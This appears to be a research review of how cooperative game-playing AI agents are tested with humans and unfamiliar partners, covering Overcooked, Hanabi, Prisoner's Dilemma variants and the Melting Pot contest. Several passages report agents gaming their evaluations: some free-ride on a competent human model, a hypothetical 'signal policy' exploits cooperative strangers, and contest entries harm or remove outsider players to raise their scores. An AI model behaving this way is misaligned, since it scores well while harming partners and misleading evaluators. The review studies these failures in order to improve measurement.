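Since 2019, researchers have run several trials with human partners in Overcooked and Hanabi, with between 20 and 241 participants. Because people learn while they play, these trials measure both how well the agent works with a stranger and how well the stranger adapts to the agent. In Overcooked, for example, someone who keeps bumping into an agent in a narrow kitchen will soon find a way round it, which most artificial test partners can't do.

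### Overcooked with a model of human play

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played a 400-step game in each of the five standard layouts, always with the same kind of agent. The agents had trained in one of three ways: by self-play, in a population of three agents that learned together, or with a model that imitated recorded human play.

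In simulation, the agent trained with the human model did much better with a human proxy than the other two agents did. With real people, it scored higher than both in three layouts and about as well as the better of the two in the rest. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant, and in some cases teams of a person and this agent outscored pairs of people.

The lead over self-play depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 of about 300 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people watched the agent or stood in its way instead of cooking, perhaps to see where it would fail, since they knew it was an AI. With all games included, the lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Leaving out uncooperative people is reasonable if they would have behaved that way with any partner, but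 someone may stop trying because the agent is unhelpful. The excluded games came fairly evenly from the three groups (11 with the self-play agent and 15 with each of the others), so there is no clear sign that the exclusions favoured one agent.

The simulations and the trial also used slightly different agents, because the researchers improved their training settings after the trial and repeated only the simulations. This could account for some of the difference between the large gain with the proxy and the smaller one with people.

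Carroll and colleagues describe informally what went wrong with the self-play agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for the person to serve the soup from it while the person was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if both cooks would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when bringing a plate to a finished soup, but usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

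### Other-play with Hanabi players

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Luck matters a lot in Hanabi, so the researchers used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

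| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost all three lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which this agent's team scored more | 15 | 3 |

The teams tied on the other two decks. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but the averages include points that teams kept after losing their third life. The official rule scores those games as zero, which leaves only 11 of the 20 games with the other-play agent and 3 of the 20 with the self-play agent. Even if all the remaining games had ended with a perfect 25, the averages would have been 13.75 and 3.75.

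The self-play agent scored high in cross-play with near-copies of itself, but not with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores that show the same mismatch. The first row below is for a hand-written program that reasons about how a person would understand its hints.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
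|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Self-play agent with the auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play agent | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Siu and colleagues warn that the studies used different test partners and conditions, so small differences between rows mean little. But when each agent played with a copy of itself, the self-play agent scored nearly twice as much as Intentional AI, and when each played with people, it scored about six points less.

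### Fictitious Co-Play

The trial in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* had 114 participants, recruited online. Each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked, four in each of five kitchens, with a different agent as partner for each of the four. After every two games, they said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a model of human play. The trial also confirmed that half-trained and untrained practice partners matter, since people scored much less with a version of the agent trained without them. Participants earned 10 cents per soup and an average bonus of $6.74, so they delivered an average of about 67 soups, or 3.4 per game, across all partners.

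People's preferences only partly matched the scores. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every other agent. Their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was barely significant (p = 0.047), although the difference in soups delivered was clear (p < 0.001). They also preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population-play agent, even though they delivered about as many soups with each.

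The researchers looked for an explanation in the recorded games. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used one pot about 55% of the time and the other 45%, close to what people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also spent more time moving than the other agents, which may mean that it and its partner blocked each other less.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the method that trained with human data. The human model used as a training partner had learned from half of the five games recorded per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had recorded 12 to 17. A better human model might have narrowed the lead.

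### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

In 2021, Siu and colleagues tested whether people would like a learned agent as much as a rule-based one. The learned agent was trained with other-play, and the rule-based one was SmartBot, the hand-written program that had failed when Bard and colleagues paired it with a learning agent. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. They rated their partner and the team after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

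Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. People still preferred SmartBot on nearly every question. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. Their ratings of the team's play correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with it.

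*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated each agent on teamwork. The rating combined six answers, including whether the person trusted the agent, understood its intentions and found it predictable. The researchers then looked for measures that predicted the rating. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

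| Measure | Correlation with the rating, all agents | Correlation without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Score in self-play | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score with agents trained by other methods | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| How often it discards a card it knows to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |

The second column excludes an agent that made random moves, which did badly on almost everything and so inflated several of the correlations. Without it, people's scores with an agent account for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.203²). Part of the reason may be that, with three scored games per partner, scores depend heavily on which cards are dealt.

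The agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best liked, so people don't always prefer hand-written programs. These agents' hints build on literal meanings, which may make them easier to follow, though the trial did not test this. Other-play received low ratings, even though it had the best average score with other kinds of AI partner. SmartBot's rating was similar to other-play's, although people had clearly preferred SmartBot in 2021.

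Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent showed that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the cases where they pressed it after a discard, that information showed that the discarded card was playable. Siu and colleagues conclude that training should penalise moves that look like obvious mistakes. They estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by about 9 of 35 points. But this estimate extrapolates beyond their data, because only the random agent made this mistake more than 0.5% of the time. With only seven other agents, one popular or unpopular agent can also change these correlations considerably.

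Neither trial included a human partner for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a study that did, as part of developing questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. The 94 participants played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by playing with the rule-based one.

### Six methods in two kitchens

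Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), with five others, including Fictitious Co-Play, Cross-Environment Cooperation and CoMeDi. They recruited 73 people online and randomly assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with an agent trained by each method, in random order, and answered questions after each game.

CECP had a significantly higher average score with people than the other methods, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in the one where they played. People also found CECP more adaptable and less frustrating than the other methods, and less often in the way. Its lead over Cross-Environment Cooperation suggests that practice with varied partners helps beyond practice in varied kitchens. But CECP also had to predict the next state of the game, so the trial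 doesn't show which of these differences caused the lead.

A 200-step game leaves time for only a few soups, so one early mistake can greatly affect the score. Only about 36 people played in each kitchen, and the results don't cover the other three standard layouts. But people played only one short game with each agent and had little time to learn its habits, so the scores come closer to measuring cooperation at first meeting than those from trials with several games per agent.

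### How researchers make human proxies

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most studies use human proxies for at least part of their testing. The usual method is behaviour cloning:

1. Record games between people.
2. Divide the recordings into two sets.
3. For each set, train a network to predict the player's next move in every recorded situation.
4. Use one network as a practice partner in training and the other as the proxy in the final test. This way the agent has never met the proxy.

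An imitator can copy people well on average and still fail over a whole game. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a move that no person would make, the chance of getting through 400 steps without one is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. Such a move may put the imitator in a situation that never occurred in the recordings, so it has learned nothing about what people do there. The clones that Carroll and colleagues trained sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place, which keeps the game going but is not how people behave.

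The clones also played better in some layouts than in others. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with a copy of themselves scored about as well as an average person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did much worse. An agent that has practised with clumsy partners may have an advantage with these weaker clones that it wouldn't have with a competent person.

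Many of the Overcooked results also depend on the same few recordings. Zhang and colleagues used the data Carroll and colleagues had released, and trained their test proxies on five recorded games per layout, or three in Forced Coordination. So few players can't represent the variety of people an agent might meet.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger proxies for Hanabi from far more data. They started with clones trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the platform hanab.live. They then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. The training minimises

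(1 − λ) L + λ KL(π_clone, π_proxy)

where L is the ordinary self-play loss, which falls as the agent plays better. KL is the same measure of difference between policies that strategic risk aversion uses, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the proxy would be free to develop its own conventions, like any self-play agent. With λ = 1, it would remain a clone. In between, it can learn to deal with situations that are missing from the recordings while keeping most of its human habits. The researchers checked this by pairing the proxies with the original clones, testing how well they predicted human moves and comparing their style of play with the recordings.

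The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent to exploit them. Each participating team registers its experiment in advance and gets 1,000 games with the proxies. Teams may also use 3,079 human games released by the researchers, few enough to encourage methods that need little human data. In a second, optional test, the agent predicts the moves in human games it has not seen. The researchers tried several existing methods, including off-belief learning, Fictitious Co-Play and a best response to a clone, and concluded that current methods still have great difficulty working with human-like partners.

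A good result in this challenge would show that an agent can work with a particular group of experienced players. All the recorded games follow the H-group conventions, a large collection of techniques that the platform's players teach each other. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, and the lowest score is 13, so no pair lost all three lives, which would have scored 0. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), pairs of people on the same platform average only 17. If the full training data resemble the released games, the proxies were trained on few of the mistakes that weaker players make. They might also be poor substitutes for the board game club members in Hu and colleagues' trial, who may not have known these conventions.

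### Who adapts to whom

Both kinds of proxy can respond to what has happened in a game, but unlike people, they don't learn a partner's habits from one game to the next. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why their agent's advantage shrank when they replaced the proxy with real people. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agents always carried a soup to the counter along the same path, even if someone was standing in the way, and people could work this out and move.

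A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent and its partner are cooks who meet 20 times in a passage and earn 1 point each time they choose compatible sides. One agent always passes on the left, while another starts on the left but changes sides after one failure. Half of partners prefer the left and half the right. A proxy never changes its preference, while a person changes sides after three failures.

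| Agent | Average with proxies | Average with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes on the left | 10 | 18.5 |
| Changes sides after one failure | 19.5 | 19.5 |

The rigid agent earns 20 points with every partner who prefers the left. It earns 0 with a proxy that prefers the right, but 17 with a person who does, because the person gives way after three failures. The flexible agent's lead therefore drops from 9.5 points with proxies to 1 with people. Someone who saw only the scores with people might conclude that both agents cooperate well, although the rigid one never adapts to its partner. Two rigid agents with opposite habits would score 0 together.

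How much people can adapt depends on how long they spend with each agent, and the trials differ widely in this respect.

| Trial | People | Games with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Five, in five different kitchens |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 | One |
| *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* | 114 | One-minute games, each with a different agent in the same kitchen |
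| Siu and colleagues, 2021 | 29 | Three |
| Siu and colleagues, 2025 | 241 | Four, of which the first does not count |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | One |

Siu and colleagues left out the first game, so they measured the partnership after people had begun to get used to the agent. Their results help predict how a lasting team will do, but they exclude the game closest to zero-shot coordination.

In the 2021 trial, Siu and colleagues found that scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, and attributed this to people adapting. But participants switched to a different agent between the sets, so the increase probably reflects practice with the game or with computer partners in general. Scores also rose within each set, which is better evidence that people were learning about a particular agent, but this increase was not quite significant (p = 0.061) and could also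 be due to practice.

People are sometimes content to adapt to their partner. One participant in the trial of *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* found it most efficient when the partner chose a role and stuck to it, which left the other role free. The participant also noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside. A rigid agent may therefore be a good partner if its habits are easy to recognise and leave the other player something useful to do.

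Researchers have to look at the agent's behaviour as well as its score to find out whether it adapts. Zhang and colleagues placed CECP in the same game situation with AI partners at different stages of training. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent was holding an onion and could finish filling one pot or add to a nearer one that needed more onions. With a well-trained partner, it usually used the nearer pot, which makes sense if the partner can be expected to add another onion. With a less trained partner, it more often filled the first pot, which ensured at least one soup. CECP's choices depended on the partner's stage of training in all five standard layouts. When it played with people, a readout of its internal state loosely correlated with how much Overcooked experience they reported, but this doesn't show that it changed its behaviour to suit them.

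### Scores without teamwork

An agent can also earn a good score by leaving the work to a capable person. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents only with a competent model of a human player, the agents in most layouts never learned to play well and let the model earn the reward. The researchers therefore trained them in self-play first and introduced the human model gradually. In one of the two positions in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the finished agent still left most of the work to the human model.

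The score a person could reach alone is a useful baseline, because the agent may have contributed nothing to a human-agent pair that scores no higher. When Carroll and colleagues selected recordings for their clones, they discarded pairs that scored below roughly this level. In Counter Circuit the cutoff was 180 points in about 1,200 steps, equivalent to 60 points, or three soups, in a standard game.

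A score well above the baseline still doesn't show that the two worked together. Interdependence is the extent to which each player's work relies on what the other does. Suppose three pairs each deliver six soups in Counter Circuit:

- In the first pair, the person and the agent each make three soups separately.
- In the second, one passes onions across the counter and the other cooks and serves them, so both contribute to every soup.
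- In the third, a very quick person makes all six while the agent stays out of the way.

All three pairs score 120 points, but only the players in the second pair depend on each other at all. A researcher could detect the difference by counting how often one player uses something the other has put down, or by removing the agent and seeing how far the score falls. In the third pair, it wouldn't fall at all. A researcher who relied on a questionnaire might also miss the problem, because the person could truthfully report that the agent was predictable, never frustrating and never in the way.

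## Games in which cooperating has a cost

Overcooked and Hanabi give every player the same score, so even a selfish agent helps its partner. Testing whether an agent would help when doing so lowers its own score requires a mixed-motive game.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one version, both earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more than defecting because each player can respond to what the other did earlier.

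### Three policies with the same training score

Suppose agents play ten rounds with each partner, and training could produce any of three policies:

- Always cooperate.
- Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- The signal policy, which cooperates if the partner opens the game with a certain signal and otherwise defects in every round. The signal costs nothing to send.

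Every agent in training sends the signal, whichever policy it follows, but the two strangers do not. The table shows the total for each policy, with the partner's total in brackets.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | With a stranger who always cooperates | With a stranger who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 (30) | 30 (30) | 0 (50) |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 (30) | 30 (30) | 9 (14) |
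| Signal policy | 30 (30) | 50 (0) | 10 (10) |

All three policies earn 30 in training. A designer who pairs agents from separate runs will not see a difference either, because they all send the signal and each still earns 30. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is zero, even though one of the three policies exploits a cooperative outsider as much as it can.

Training return alone does not determine how an agent will behave in new situations. Two policies that make the same moves in every situation that occurs in training earn the same return, but they can still differ completely in situations that training left out. The agent that learned to follow an expert, in the study by Shah and colleagues, is a real example.

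One objection is that return is not the only influence on what an agent learns. A policy of cooperating only with partners who send the signal has to check for it, while "always cooperate" has nothing to check. If a learning algorithm tends to find policies with fewer conditions, it will produce an agent that ignores a signal that is always present. This is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on a property of the algorithm that can't be confirmed from the training score. The same tendency would also favour "always cooperate" over tit-for-tat, producing an agent that any defector can exploit. It is also unclear which policies are simple for a neural network. If every partner in training sent the signal, training has not determined how the network will treat a partner who doesn't.

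Adding other partners to the training can make the policies' average returns differ, but the policy the designer wants does not always have the highest return. The next table shows each policy's average return when one game in ten is with an outsider who does not send the signal and the other nine are with copies.

| Outsider in one game out of ten | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Signal policy |
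|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| Always cooperates | 30.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.4 |

The signal policy earns the most when the outsiders are defectors or unconditional cooperators. It does worst only when they retaliate, earning 14 of a possible 30 points. Training that rewards each agent for its own points needs to include outsiders who return cooperation.

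### Learning to reciprocate

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often fail to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and learns that defecting earns a higher reward, so both end up defecting. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested two methods that avoid this outcome and measured whether the cooperation carried over to partners from other training runs.

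The first method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent takes into account that its partner is learning too, and that its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. If each agent has a single adjustable parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, the first agent's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected returns, δ is the size of the agent's learning step, and η is the size of the step it expects its partner to take. The term with δ alone is ordinary learning. The last term multiplies how much a change in the partner would benefit the agent by how much the agent's own parameter alters the direction in which the partner learns.

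A long Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this leads to reciprocity. Bob cooperates with probability q in each round. Alice cooperates with probability k if Bob cooperated in the previous round, and defects if he didn't. Ignoring the first round, their average payoffs per round are

Alice: 1 + 4q − kq − kq²

Bob: 1 + 4kq − q − kq²

When k and q are both 0.5, Alice loses 0.75 per round for each unit increase in k, so ordinary learning makes her respond less to Bob's cooperation. But a higher k also increases what Bob gains by cooperating more, at a rate of 3, and Alice gains at a rate of 3 when he does so. The extra term is therefore 9η, which outweighs the loss of 0.75 when η is above about 0.08, and Alice then learns to reciprocate more.

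The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, extends tit-for-tat to games where no single move is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". In the version that Stastny and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Train a pair of cooperative policies that together maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of the two players' rewards.
2. Train a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as low as possible.
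3. During play, start with the cooperative policy. At each step, compare the partner's move with what the cooperative policy would have done in its place, and keep a running total of what the partner has gained by departing from it.
4. When the total shows that the partner is defecting, switch to punishment. Simulate the game to decide how long the punishment should last, and then return to cooperation.

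Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Both do well if each takes only its own colour, but if both chase every coin, the gains and losses cancel and each averages about 0.

Agents trained with either method generally kept cooperating with partners from other training runs in both games. The methods also aim to produce agents that retaliate, so their cooperation does not depend on the partner's goodwill. However, the partners in these tests were trained with the same method as the agents, so the results don't show how the agents would treat a partner built on other principles. The methods also require unusual knowledge, since approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs to know the partner's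 rewards even during play, and the exact version of LOLA needs to know them during training.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Both of those games have one obvious way to cooperate. Many real negotiations have several outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement, but each side favours a different one. Stastny and colleagues call a game like this a bargaining problem. Their smallest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players repeatedly choose between B and S. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

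| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can gain by defecting here, since any mismatch gives both of them nothing. The difficulty is deciding which match is fair. Players can decide this with a welfare function, which gives each outcome a single value. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the lower payoff, and the Nash function multiplies them. The last row below uses the expected payoffs, 3 and 1.5, for players who toss a coin that both can see and play B or S accordingly.

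| Outcome | Utilitarian (sum) | Egalitarian (lower payoff) | Nash (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each function favours a different outcome, and each rests on a respectable principle. All three are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the value. If one company trains player 1 to be utilitarian and another trains player 2 to be egalitarian, player 1 always chooses B and player 2 always chooses S. Both earn 0 in every round, although each follows a rule for cooperating. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

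This problem arises only in asymmetric games. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for one match and 2, 3 for the other, every impartial welfare function would recommend choosing between them with a fair coin, provided that the players had one. In the lever game and in Hanabi, the players' interests do not conflict, because they are indifferent between conventions that work equally well. A cross-play score of 0 can occur in all these games, but a designer who blamed it on arbitrary labels in the asymmetric game would miss a real conflict of interest.

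In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, different training runs of LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function, settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, pairs trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, while pairs trained on different functions did much worse.

They also built a bargaining version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. Both players must step on one of them together to collect it, which always benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the other coin. Always collecting the joint coin gives the highest total, but the split is more equal if the disadvantaged player sometimes takes the other coin. Utilitarian agents sometimes mistook this different idea of fairness for selfish defection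 and punished it, so their method for enforcing cooperation made matters worse.

### Flexibility and exploitation

To reduce such failures, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat has a set of welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the partner's moves fit another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only moves that fit no function in the set.

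In the game with B and S, suppose both agents accept either norm and each picks one at random, with equal probability, until they match. They match with probability one half each round, so they lose one round on average before agreeing. The average is the same if only one agent is flexible. Two agents fixed on different norms lose every round.

The experiments also showed a benefit from accepting more than one norm. In the bargaining Coin Game, a score of 1 means a pair did as well as possible under at least one of the welfare functions. A purely utilitarian agent scored 0.82 with another utilitarian agent, 0.12 with one that also cared about equality, and 0.69 with one that accepted both norms. Agents failed to coordinate when they accepted no norm in common.

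A flexible agent gets a lower payoff when its partner is stubborn. The table shows the average payoff per round in the game with B and S, excluding rounds lost before the players agree. A stubborn player accepts only the outcome it prefers, and two flexible players reach each outcome half the time.

| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
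| **Player 1 stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other side is flexible, each designer does better with a stubborn agent. Player 1 earns 4 instead of 3, and player 2 earns 2 instead of 1.5. If both designers build stubborn agents for this reason, both earn nothing. Designers who expect a stubborn partner do better with a flexible agent, but then they accept the agreement that is worse for them.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better training can't remove this trade-off. Suppose it is an equilibrium for both players to follow the same norm, meaning that neither can gain by departing from it alone. Then player 1 can't earn more than 2 by holding to the utilitarian norm with an egalitarian partner, or it would have had a reason to abandon the egalitarian agreement. Likewise, player 2 can't earn more than 1 by holding to the egalitarian norm with a utilitarian partner. The fair coin gives them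 3 and 1.5, each above that player's limit, but it requires players who are willing to give up their preferred norm, and a stubborn partner can exploit that willingness.

The agents in these experiments used welfare functions written by people and a fixed procedure for switching between them. Agents face a harder problem when they have to infer a stranger's idea of fairness without knowing its rewards.

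### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a set of tests for agents that have to deal with unfamiliar partners, often in larger groups and in games with mixed motives. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe how it works:

1. Developers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game environment called a substrate. They may train as long as they like and by any method.
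2. The testers place some of these agents in the same environment with players they have never met, the background population. The agents don't learn any further.
3. The score is the average return of the focal players. It does not include the background players' returns.

In visitor mode, the focal players are a minority and may need to adapt to the majority's habits. In resident mode, they are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. Another test uses copies of one policy for every player, which exposes policies that rely on others to do a particular job.

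The testers train the background players with special rewards and combine their behaviours with simple scripts. In Clean Up, for example, players earn reward by harvesting food, which grows more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river earns no reward directly, so each player would prefer others to do it. One background player cleans only while others are cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in 21 environments. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which rewarded an agent for its own points, and (except in purely competitive games) a prosocial version, in which all the agents shared their rewards. The prosocial agents generally scored lower in the tests. In the multi-player versions of Bach or Stravinsky and the Stag Hunt, a game that rewards cooperation well but only if others cooperate too, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms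 did about as well in training as the selfish ones. With unfamiliar players, they scored much closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to training with cooperators alone, which left the agents open to exploitation by defectors, as "always cooperate" is in the ten-round example.

In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. Sharing rewards gives each agent a reason to clean, although it can also encourage free-riding, as it did in experiments by Qu and colleagues.

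A prosocial agent with a low test score may still have been a good partner. Leibo and colleagues found that background players in visitor mode earned higher returns, on average, with prosocial agents. These returns are closer to a measure of an agent's willingness to benefit others than the main Melting Pot score, which excludes them.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall but did best in Clean Up and several other environments, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt result contrasts with the 2021 result, so the effect of sharing rewards seems to depend on details of the algorithms and tests. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent would need to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation.

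Some of the new scenarios test whether agents can accept a norm they dislike. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant berries of different colours. Berries ripen fastest if nearly all are the same colour, but players prefer different colours. One scenario puts four players who prefer red among twelve who plant green. The four do best if they plant green too.

When Agapiou and colleagues watched agents play Coins, a version of the Coin Game, they found that none had learned to cooperate. All the tested methods still appear to do well in the published scores, because Melting Pot rates them against an agent that moves at random, and random play in Coins earns a large negative score.

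### What won the contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 contest that used four of the Melting Pot environments, including Clean Up and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the final round, the organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams scored higher than the best earlier method.

The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each environment, that could distinguish the team's own agents from the background players. High-scoring entries often left the background players with low returns, and this was worst among hand-written programs. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team removed the only outsider and then shared the territory. This is the signal policy, except that the agents recognize teammates instead of relying on a signal.

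The organisers had not expected trained agents to exploit the difference between teammates and outsiders, and they had not planned for hand-written agents. The contest is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the scoring than of what training produces. In the ten-round example, where each policy plays a copy of itself, the friendly stranger and the defector, the signal policy averages 30 points, tit-for-tat 23 and "always cooperate" 20. A contest that counts only these points would rank the signal policy first, even though the friendly stranger earns nothing from playing it. Trivedi and colleagues recommend measuring the outsiders' returns as well.

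Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of social behaviour it called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of the labels to model each entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors:

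expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

For each of the seven behaviours, λ is the estimated probability that the entry has that ability if the scenario calls for it, and otherwise a base rate that is the same for all seven. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 for reciprocity. Multiplying the seven λs gives an expected score of 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario with no special demands and 0.95⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 in one that calls only for reciprocity.

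The entries with the highest contest scores had higher base rates, meaning they did well in scenarios that called for none of these behaviours. Some lower-ranked entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward social ability.

The researchers acknowledge that some labels applied to only a few scenarios and that others overlapped. The model also predicted several entries' scores poorly, so they left those entries out of the comparison of abilities. The ability estimates are based on each entry's own score, so an agent that exploited others in a scenario labelled "reciprocity" would appear to be good at reciprocity. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which covers a later contest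 with language-model agents, also emphasizes unfamiliar partners.

### Teaching a selfish partner to cooperate

Partners in Melting Pot have finished learning by the time of the test. Some recent work asks whether an agent can bring a partner that is still learning to cooperate. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent for two-player games that never sees its partner's rewards. It estimates them by imagining that it has changed places with its partner. The value of an action is

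Q(own move, partner's move) + α × Q(partner's predicted reply, own move)

where Q is the return that the agent expects for itself. In the second term, it puts the partner's predicted reply in its own place and its own move in the partner's, so this term stands for what the partner would earn.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma gives 4 points for defecting on a cooperator. The other payoffs are still 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With α = 1, the agent values its partner's points as much as its own. In a single round, if it expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent cooperates in both cases, so it is easy to exploit. In the experiment, this version averaged 0.7 points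 per round, while its partner, a selfish learner using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), averaged 3.7.

The full version therefore adds a second policy, which has a minus sign in place of the plus and so tries to harm the partner. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much less the partner's moves have been worth to it than a cooperative partner's would have been. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and tries cooperating again.

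Morri and colleagues tried this with a PPO partner that kept learning. In one experiment, the reciprocating agent had learned both of its policies beforehand, and in the other it learned them while playing. The table shows the two players' combined reward per round at the end of training.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with pre-trained reciprocator | PPO with reciprocator that is still learning |
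|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
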